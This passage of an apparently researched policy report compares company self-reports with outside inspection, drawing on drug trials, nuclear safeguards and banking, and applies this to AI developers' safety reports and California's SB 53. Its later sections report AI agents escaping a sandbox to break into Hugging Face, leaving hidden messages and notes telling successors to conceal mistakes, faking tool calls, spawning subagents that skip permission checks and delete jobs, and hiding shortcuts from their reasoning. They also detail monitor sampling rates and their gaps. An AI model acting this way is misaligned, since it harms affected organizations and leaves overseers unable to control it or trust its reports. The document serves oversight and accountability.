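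Turner and colleagues think that new rules probably caused much of the improvement. In 2005 journals began requiring companies to register trials in advance, and in 2007 Congress made registration compulsory. But lawsuits and bad publicity might have had the same effect without the rules. Enforcement has been lax, and more than $5 billion in accrued fines remained uncollected by the time of the 2022 study.

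The FDA's complete set of results is a success for compelled self-reporting, since the companies ran the trials and submitted the data. The agency receives the plan for each trial before it begins, so it knows how many results to expect and what each trial was supposed to measure. This solves the problem in Milgrom's model, where the buyer cannot verify how much data the seller has in total. The FDA can also refuse to let a company sell a drug, which gives the company a strong reason to comply. The American state AI laws do not require developers to announce tests before running them, and none makes a release depend on the regulator's approval.

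### Inspection findings that stayed in the files

The FDA also sends inspectors to the clinics and hospitals where trials take place. They compare patients' records with the data the site submitted, and sometimes find fraud. This is a fairly pure form of direct access, but the findings mostly stay within the agency.

Seife (2015) compared FDA inspection findings with published trial results in *Research Misconduct Identified by the US Food and Drug Administration*. He gathered documents on 421 inspections that had found serious violations, then looked for articles about the affected trials. He could link specific violations to 57 published trials, of which 22 involved false information. Only three of the 78 articles about the 57 trials mentioned the problems, and no correction or retraction followed. In about three quarters of cases, the inspection had ended at least six months before the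 article came out.

Some of the omissions were important. Inspectors visited 16 sites in one trial of the blood thinner rivaroxaban and found serious violations at eight. The FDA judged the whole study unreliable, but the article presenting the results mentioned none of this. In a trial of another blood thinner, apixaban, a Chinese site had apparently altered patient records. Without that site's patients, the trial would not have shown a statistically significant reduction in deaths.

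Seife searched only for trials in which inspectors had found serious problems, a category in which the FDA put only about 2% of its 644 inspections in 2013. His figures therefore do not estimate how common misconduct is. They also do not show that every author hid something, because many trials ran at dozens of sites, and the researcher who received an inspection report did not necessarily write the article.

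The FDA usually excludes data from such sites when it evaluates a drug, so its decisions suffered less than those of doctors who read only the journals. Outsiders who asked for the documents got heavily redacted copies. Seife could identify 101 of the roughly 600 trials they mentioned.

### Nuclear declarations and undeclared sites

Nuclear inspectors have the most experience with reports that omit something important. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to judge whether a government's declaration of its nuclear material is accurate and complete. Until the 1990s, its inspectors mainly checked accuracy. They visited declared sites, counted and measured the material there, and compared the totals with the government's accounts.

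Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear center at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in order. After Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA far wider powers, and inspectors uncovered a large secret program to enrich uranium for weapons. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment away from a military base while soldiers fired warning shots. Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter before the war.

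The earlier inspections had not been careless. The material Iraq had declared was where it was supposed to be, and counting it more carefully would not have revealed the rest. In principle the IAEA could have requested a special inspection elsewhere, but it had never used this power to visit an undeclared site, and it had little information about where to look.

North Korea's declaration failed sooner because it contradicted the physical evidence. In May 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from used reactor fuel, on one occasion in 1990. Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped laboratory surfaces to collect tiny particles.

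The samples contained a kind of clock. One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14.3 years and decays into americium. Chemical separation removes the americium that has already formed, so the clock starts again from zero. After $t$ years, the ratio of new americium to remaining plutonium-241 is approximately

$$e^{\lambda t} - 1, \quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 2}{14.3}$$

The ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 in separated plutonium is about 5% after one year, 10% after two and 16% after three. If North Korea had separated plutonium only once, all the samples should have given the same date. The IAEA concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

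The samples proved that the declaration was incomplete but could not show whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing. To find out, the IAEA asked to visit two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty that required the inspections. An examiner can therefore show that something is missing without being able to find it, and asking for more access may lead the inspected party to withdraw the access it already allows.

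The IAEA responded to these failures with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that it approved in 1997. It broadens both what governments must declare and where inspectors may go:

- Governments must describe work that involves no nuclear material, such as fuel-cycle research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. They must also list their uranium mines, every building on a nuclear site, and exports of specialized equipment.
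- Inspectors can go anywhere on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or sometimes two hours if they are already there. They can also request access to other locations to resolve an inconsistency, and take environmental samples.

The wider declarations help mainly because inspectors can compare them with other information. If one country reports exporting equipment that the buyer has not declared, the IAEA has a reason to ask questions. A government may restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, but it must make reasonable efforts to answer their question another way. This is stricter than the American state AI laws, which require only an explanation.

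The IAEA limits its conclusions to what its access can support. For a country without the Additional Protocol, it reports only on whether declared nuclear material has remained in peaceful use. It needs the wider access that the protocol provides before it will conclude that all the country's nuclear material has remained in peaceful use. An AI examiner who has checked every claim in a model report should likewise say only that those claims are accurate, because the company may have another model that the report doesn't mention.

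More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but adopting it is voluntary. North Korea never adopted it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021. Frontier AI is also harder to inspect in some ways than nuclear material. Plutonium leaves traces that a government cannot easily remove, whereas a developer controls the logs that record what it has trained. Computing power may be the closest physical equivalent, since an examiner who knew how much a company had could ask what all of it was being used for.

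### Access that did not help

Some examiners appear to have direct access but are using something the company prepared for them. Facebook gave academic researchers a large dataset on how its users interacted with links so they could study misinformation. In 2021 it admitted that the data left out about half of its American users, those whose political leanings were unclear. The researchers had believed everyone was included, and some had spent years on analyses that the error undermined.

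Facebook attributed the omission to a technical error, which no one can confirm or refute from the data alone. The researchers had a huge amount of material and could analyze it however they liked, but they could not see how the company had produced it. Fabio Giglietto, an Italian researcher, discovered the problem when he found that the dataset did not match a separate report Facebook had published on its most widely viewed content. He was comparing one self-report with another, which exposed the mistake because the company had not made the same error in both.

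In other cases the examiner finds problems but does too little about them. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. The Federal Reserve supervised the bank and had long had access to its internal records and managers. In its review, published the following month, the Federal Reserve acknowledged that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was, and that when they did identify problems, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough.

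In late 2021, the supervisors raised six concerns about how the bank managed its cash needs, and a year later they raised another about its exposure to rising interest rates. When the bank collapsed, 31 of their findings were still open, about three times as many as at similar banks. Earlier, when the bank's own model showed that it was breaking its limits on interest rate risk, managers had changed the model's assumptions instead of reducing the risk.

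According to the review, supervisors had come to feel they needed a great deal of evidence before acting. AI examiners face the same danger, because their evidence about the most serious risks will often be ambiguous. If a regulator had received METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace, it would still have needed to know what it was required to do in response.

### Which checks expose which failures

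The cases differ in what went wrong, and a check that exposes one type of failure can easily miss another.

| What went wrong | Cases | What exposed it | What would have missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigged test result | Volkswagen | A test that the company did not expect | Repeating the official test |
| Slanted estimate | Banks short of capital | Later losses, and other banks' estimates for the same loans | Reading one bank's report by itself |
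| Omission | Iraq, North Korea, antidepressant trials | Access beyond the declared sites, physical samples, and a list of all trials | Confirming each reported item |
| Poor method or honest error | Methane; by its own account, Facebook | Direct measurement, or a second dataset | Checking that the reporter followed its own procedure |
| Finding without enough action | Silicon Valley Bank | The bank's collapse | More access |

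An examiner can find a false statement by testing the report's claims. To find an omission, the examiner needs information from outside the report, such as a register of planned tests or a record of equipment purchases. Many rules for checking reports cover only false statements. Gujarat's reformed audits, for example, did nothing about the plants that filed no report.

Intent matters less for detection than for punishment. Aircraft surveys would have found the missing methane whether companies had hidden it or used the wrong averages. The same applies to safety cases. A second engineer could have spotted the many errors in the one for Britain's Nimrod aircraft without knowing why anyone had made them. A regulator that can act only against deliberate deception will therefore leave many misleading reports uncorrected.

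The known cases probably make omissions look rarer than they are, because a suspicious reader can test a false figure but usually has no reason to look for an unreported site or model. Iraq's secret program, for example, came to light only because the country lost a war.

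## What AI developers' written reports say and leave out

The simplest way to find gaps in a developer's reports is to check them against a list of what they should contain. Researchers at Stanford and other universities do this for the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether they disclose how much computing power they used to train a model. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025, when the index covered 13 companies. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in the middle.

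Much of the rise in 2024 may have come from the researchers inviting companies to submit their own answers, since each company disclosed something new on nearly 17 questions on average. In 2025 the researchers changed the questions and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, so part of the fall probably reflects a harder test. The rise and fall therefore don't simply show companies becoming more open and then more secretive. The 2024 result is perhaps more useful to a regulator, because it suggests that companies hold information they are willing to publish once somebody asks a specific question.

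The index measures how much a company discloses, and a false answer could earn the same point as a true one. It is also hard to tell from public documents whether a company has done nothing or just hasn't published what it does. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept their promises. The average score was just over 50% overall but only 17% for protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero. Those 11 presumably do something to protect such valuable assets, but they had published nothing that earned a point.

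A report can also contain everything on the list and still fail to justify its conclusion. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, made this criticism of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He said that models often did well in the companies' published results from tests for dangerous capabilities, and that the companies usually didn't explain why those results indicated safety. If a model scores 60% on a laboratory troubleshooting test and human experts average 40%, readers need to know why the company still thinks the model would be little help to a novice making a weapon.

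Stein-Perlman also thought the companies were underestimating what their models could do and giving too little detail for outsiders to tell by how much. This was one critic's reading, made without a formal scoring scheme, and the companies have since replaced all the models involved. But anyone can repeat the exercise on a newer report by asking which scores would have changed the company's conclusion.

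### Following their own rules

SB 53 gives outsiders something firmer to check, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and then follow it. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking this rule at least three times. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, explains that OpenAI's framework, published in May, commits the company to assess each new model in four categories:

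- cyber offense
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

OpenAI is supposed to give each model a risk tier from one to three in every category. But it included no tiers in the documents it published with the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under its older Preparedness Framework and had put Astra in the highest category for cyber risk. The company said the newer framework explains how its existing practices meet particular legal requirements. According to the Midas Project, however, the older framework includes no assessment of loss of control, the danger that OpenAI's models had just demonstrated.

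The published documents can't settle this dispute, because OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. If it never assigned them, perhaps nobody did the loss-of-control assessment that the framework promises. An examiner with insider access could probably find out in an afternoon. For now, the claim remains an allegation that only the attorney general could take to court.

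A company can also reduce the risk of breaking its promises by making fewer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites the latest AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades nine AI companies. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger levels. A compliance study that compares each company only with its own current framework would not detect these changes, and might rate a company more highly after it weakened its rules.

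### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. To measure their full ability, it had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. The models were working as agents, using software tools with little human direction, in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. They escaped through a service that supplied them with software and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

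According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), about 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days, and Hugging Face found that they had accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face thinks the agents were looking for the answers to their test, but investigators disagree about the motive.

The dates are important for judging incident reports. Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026), in *Deviant Machines*, reconstruct them from the accounts of OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR:

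| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents in OpenAI's software store |
| Late May | Agents begin to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices problematic behavior |
| 4 July | The agents' activity causes an outage, and OpenAI rebuilds the store, erasing their messages |
| 8 July | Agents start exchanging messages there again |
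| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing which model was responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own testing |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident within about a day of making the connection, so it would have met even a 72-hour deadline that began on 20 July. A shorter deadline would have made little difference, because the company did not know it had anything to report. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion.

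In late May, about six weeks before the attack, one OpenAI team saw signs that something was wrong, but the company did not respond adequately. If a law sets a reporting deadline that runs from when "the company" discovers an incident, lawyers could argue about whether one team's suspicion counts as discovery. An examiner with insider access who read internal messages or spoke to that team in June might have asked why nobody had acted.

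Early reports can also be wrong about causes. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had reached real computer systems during hacking exercises. It blamed the test setup more than the models, partly because the models had stated in their written reasoning that they were in a simulation. In September, after further study, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased. It changed its explanation of why the models had acted, but not its account of which models were involved. A regulator should therefore ask for the facts quickly and expect a better explanation later.

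### Why the law did not require a report

According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The main reason is that the law's loss-of-control category requires a death or injury, and the attack caused neither.

Another reason, according to KQED, is that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. This seems too broad, because the exclusion applies only to the category for models that deceive their developer, and only to "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so deception during the test could arguably still count.

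METR found some evidence of deception, with agents experimenting with faking tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. But to meet the definition, the deception must also demonstrate a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that agents capable of this attack might cause a catastrophe next time, while OpenAI could reply that these agents were only trying to pass a test. Lemieux and Abouzeid studied 18 incidents involving AI agents and concluded that nearly all appeared to fall outside the definition, though they left the final answer to a separate legal analysis.

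The gap was deliberate. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law, but by September he argued that Governor Gavin Newsom should have accepted a broader earlier draft. Even under a broader law, the public might have learned nothing, because companies send incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services and don't have to publish them.

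OpenAI has since tried to fill this gap with its own disclosure rules. After journalists reported that more of its agents had misbehaved on the public internet, in incidents separate from the Hugging Face attack, the company wrote on X that it was "past time for us to define standards" for disclosing such cases. It promised a framework within weeks, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. OpenAI published the framework on 16 September. These rules may well reveal incidents that SB 53 doesn't cover, but OpenAI can change them and still decides which events meet its definition.

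### What California's subpoena produced

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was able to investigate without SB 53. In September he announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and on 30 September he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. He alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions.

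The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the complaint says 27 incidents were publicly disclosed. If both figures are based on the same definition of an incident, the public had heard about no more than a third of the cases the company knew of.

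The larger number is still a self-report, because investigators got it by questioning OpenAI. They allege that the company refused to give details of all the incidents. Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes their complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. On this account, although the state had a right to demand documents, investigators did not get enough to understand what had happened in most of the 80 cases.

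OpenAI disputes that it hides its failures. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, published technical and independent reports, and worked constructively with the attorney general. He also objected that the state was singling out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

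OpenAI has published far more about its failures than any law required. It has said publicly that it needs months to go through its logs and that it has been notifying dozens of affected organizations. Some of the unpublished cases may have been minor or still under review, but outsiders can't judge whether they were minor without seeing them. The state's allegations remain unproven for much the same reason.

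The lawsuit could lead to a court order that changes OpenAI's behavior, but the basic fines are small. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the fines would total $400,000. The court might count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations. Those profits could be much larger than the fines.

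### Incidents that nobody counts

Even the figure of 80 is probably too low, because a company can report only the incidents that it notices. Suppose that $N$ incidents occur. Monitors cover a share $c$ of them and recognize a share $d$ of those they cover, and the company reports a share $r$ of those it recognizes. The number of reports is then

$$N \times c \times d \times r$$

If 200 incidents occur and monitors cover 20% of them and recognize 80% of those, a company that reports everything it finds will report 32. Heavier penalties for concealment can increase only the reporting rate $r$, which is already 100% here. They might reduce the coverage $c$, since a company that halved its monitoring would report 16 incidents and look twice as safe.

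Lemieux and Abouzeid use AI companies' own publications to show that their monitoring is incomplete. OpenAI's monitors covered 20% of samples in the training runs behind two of its reported cases, though this figure does not measure how much of its activity OpenAI monitors overall. In one case, models left notes telling later versions of themselves to conceal mistakes, and OpenAI caught this six weeks later.

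Monitoring one sample in five is quite good at finding common behavior, but it often misses rare behavior, and the most serious incidents may be rare. If a model does something in 20 separate samples, the chance that none of them is monitored is about 1%. If it does it in only one sample, the chance is 80%.

Anthropic's coverage varies much more. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that its monitoring does not cover all internal use, and that its first search for hacking-test incidents missed one of the four that it eventually disclosed. A security blogger's summary of the company's report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives more detail on its two monitoring systems:

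| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Model outputs with extended reasoning, from common agent systems | All |
| Important tool calls from common coding-agent systems | 25% |
| Model outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

According to the blogger, all the hacking incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of misalignment risk happened in traffic where the monitoring system sampled 0.2% of requests. If the system samples each request independently, the chance that it picks at least one request from an episode is about 18% for an episode of 100 requests and 86% for one of 1,000. The system must also detect the hacking in the requests it samples. After filtering, human reviewers look at about 50 cases a week.

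Anthropic discovered one failure only because it caused damage. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent created other agents that could skip permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic thinks this agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but says it has no monitoring record to confirm this. If the agent had copied data instead of deleting jobs, Anthropic might never have known.

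Outsiders have found some of what companies missed. Transluce, an independent research lab, searched the public records of a website-scanning service and found that AI agents had tried to exploit weaknesses of public data providers on three occasions in May and June. It linked two of the three to the OpenAI agents and found a similar pattern as early as 6 March, about two months before the first incident that any company had disclosed. This method works only when agents leave traces on systems that outsiders can search, so it would not have found the deleted jobs at Anthropic.

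It is risky to compare companies by the number of incidents they report. KQED noted in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers to have publicly disclosed containment failures. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had none, or may not have looked as hard. OpenAI warns that its reports do not show how often misalignment occurs. To estimate the rate, a reader would need to know how much activity the company monitored and how reliable the monitors were. Of the incident reports Lemieux and Abouzeid studied, only the UK AI Security Institute's account of its own tests gave the number of runs. It recorded unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs.

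### Faults that an outside tester would have missed

Companies also disclose problems that outsiders would have had little chance of finding. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, to stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these were off for all traffic from outside contractors who rate its models' answers. According to the summary in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, this involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges.

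An evaluator testing the public version of Claude during those eleven months would have found the classifiers working normally. Even an examiner who read the classifier logs might have been falsely reassured, because the setting that disabled blocking also stopped the system from recording what it would have flagged. Only someone who knew this separate channel existed and checked its configuration could have seen the fault.

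Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The search flagged 62 transcripts, not counting those from deliberate safety testing. Outsiders cannot easily confirm that result, and the search could have missed something. Still, the disclosure was against the company's immediate interest, since it had to concede that an important safeguard had failed for almost a year and raise an earlier risk rating. Anthropic disclosed the failure even though it had caused no known injury and so would not obviously have counted as a reportable incident under SB 53.

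In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google disclosed that one training run included a penalty for taking shortcuts, which it had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but it did not necessarily take fewer. The share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An outside tester who could read the model's reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the model was honest, because a model that has learned not to mention shortcuts looks more honest than one that admits to them. To find the cause, the tester would have needed the training records or an earlier version of the model for comparison. Google cited the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

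## The same AI risk claims read from outside and inside

METR has several times reviewed an Anthropic risk report with access to some of the material behind it. These reviews are the closest thing to a direct comparison between a developer's self-report and an examiner's own reading. In each of five reviews between October 2025 and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low or very low. But it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in two of them, and in the latest of the five it thought the public report understated how much Anthropic's research had sped up.

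### The pilot review of October 2025

Anthropic's pilot report covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company considered nine ways Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 could commit sabotage, such as hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting the training data of their successors. It judged the risk very low but not negligible.

According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the report with and without its redactions. They also interviewed key employees and saw a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of data from tests of the model's behavior, and the evidence Anthropic had used to decide that Opus 4 was below one of its danger thresholds.

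METR also asked Anthropic to complete an assurance checklist, a set of written questions to confirm assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on. For example, finding no sign of bad intentions in a model's written reasoning is reassuring only if training has not taught the model to leave such signs out, as may have happened by accident at Google. Only the company knows how it trained the model. METR asked follow-up questions about how strongly Anthropic's training could have pushed a model to do this, how the company checked the accuracy of its monitors, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report.

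METR had used a similar checklist earlier in 2025, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5. The model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take professionals around two hours and 17 minutes. Such a score can be too low if the examiner prompts the model badly or the model deliberately underperforms. Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5* notes that OpenAI gave METR the model's full reasoning and background information, which let METR assess the model more confidently than usual. But METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers reviewed its report.

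Answers to a checklist are still self-reports, and METR could not publish Anthropic's answers. But the examiner chooses the questions, and a specific written answer is easier to disprove later than a vague reassurance.

METR's comments changed the pilot report before the public saw it. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised the report and answered some of the objections directly, the final version listed three significant issues and nine minor ones. METR also wanted readers to know more about the redacted evidence on how Opus 4 compared with earlier models. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the growth in effective computing power, but kept the figure private. METR thought the redactions were fairly small and struck a reasonable balance.

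The published report was therefore better than the one Anthropic would have released without a reviewer. Comparing it with METR's final review makes what a company writes by itself look better than it is.

One disagreement remained after the revisions. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that the model might not need to, because it could act on bad goals more or less by instinct, without writing anything down. METR considered this unlikely, given experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited abilities. More documents would probably not have settled the question, since Anthropic did not know the answer either. METR also acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

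### A conclusion that needed other evidence

In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026). Anthropic had published the report on 11 February. The process again led to revisions, and on 3 March Anthropic sent METR a new version, which METR expected the updated public report to resemble. The nonpublic evidence METR received included five passages missing from the public text.

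Two months later, METR reviewed a different argument, in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. This was the review that found the miscounted survey answer. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of what had emerged since the model's release, including METR's own test results and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research.

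Most of this reassuring evidence existed because Opus 4.6 was commercially available. Outsiders could test it, and thousands of customers would have noticed if it could run a laboratory by itself. An unreleased model has no such record, so a reviewer who finds the company's evidence inadequate has little other evidence to use.

METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation. AI could greatly accelerate research well before it replaced researchers, which could also be dangerous. METR recommended that Anthropic report other measures that would give earlier warning. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) included an updated threshold for automated AI research, and the company gave its view of how much AI was speeding up its work. METR's objection may have contributed to this, though Anthropic had other reasons to revisit the subject as its models improved.

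Meanwhile, METR was finding it harder to assess models from tests alone. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, so METR could not use the tasks to measure the upper limit of its abilities. METR thought the model was roughly in line with the existing trend, and a small amount of information from Anthropic supported this. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but that a more confident answer would require more time, more tests and more information from the company. Examiners with black-box access may therefore depend more on self-reports as models become too capable for their tests to measure.

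### Low risk for a different reason

Anthropic's August report also covered misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment pervading a model's behavior, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment.

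In October, Jurkovic and colleagues at METR reviewed this argument using the internal version of the report, without the data behind it. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

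This difference matters more for the next model than for the current one. If a model is safe because it is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, making it more capable makes it less safe. The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A regulator who saw only that both parties rated the risk "low" would miss this disagreement.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these made the reviewers think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outside reader could therefore have got the overall risk about right but trusted the safeguards too much.

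A company's report can list only the weaknesses the company already knows about, but outsiders can find new ones by trying to defeat its monitoring systems. In March a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In a similar exercise at OpenAI, published in October, one tester each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, also found new weaknesses, according to METR.

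### Three readings of one speed-up

The November case allows the fullest comparison because it includes a public self-report, a private one and an outside assessment of nearly the same question. In August, Anthropic told the public that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company said AI assistance had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private report, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and it considered a higher figure plausible.

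METR then did its own assessment at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, using internal data and about 15 interviews but not the unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

Much of the numerical evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025.

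| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic's private report | Just under 2, with more than 2 plausible |
| METR, from one leading indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR, main analysis of the benchmark index | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analyzing the index | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 |
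| Most of the METR team, from all the evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The result also depends on what METR assumed about the distribution of task difficulty, and most alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR gave two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

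The interviews gave no simple explanation either. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, but with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason for the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but its estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration was largely a judgement.

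Anthropic and METR were also measuring slightly different things. Anthropic compared its research with how fast it would have gone without AI. METR compared the rate at which the company's models were improving with the rate before October 2025, and factors such as hiring could have raised that too. If the rate doubled from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the rate without AI's extra contribution would have been 1.2. AI would then have multiplied it by

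$$\frac{2}{2 - 0.8} \approx 1.7$$

The full effect of AI would be somewhat larger, because Anthropic's researchers were already getting some help from it in the earlier period. Still, by this rough calculation, "not yet by a factor of 2" could have been true even in October. The company's sentence was misleading mainly because it sounded more certain than the private report.

METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic hardly changed the central estimate of how much AI had sped up the company's research. METR did learn how uncertain the estimate was, which explanations it could rule out, and how much depended on evidence the public had never seen. But it could not establish whether the speedup was above or below a factor of two. If a law imposed new duties on a company once AI had doubled its research speed, an examiner with this much access still could not have told the regulator whether those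 duties applied.

METR thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Anthropic changed its position less than three months after the August report, though the filing does not show that METR influenced the change.

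METR's review also came late, 113 days after the period covered by Anthropic's report ended on 15 July. If Anthropic's models were improving at twice the old rate, their progress in those 113 days would have taken more than seven months at the old rate. By then, METR had evaluated two newer models, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5.

### What readers have to take on trust

METR's published assessment omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that could help competitors move faster. METR could say where redactions affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

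Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. This is a serious argument, since a full public account of how AI speeds up research might spread the acceleration that worries people. But withholding the details also suits Anthropic's commercial interests, and outsiders can't tell from the published text which reason justified which redaction.

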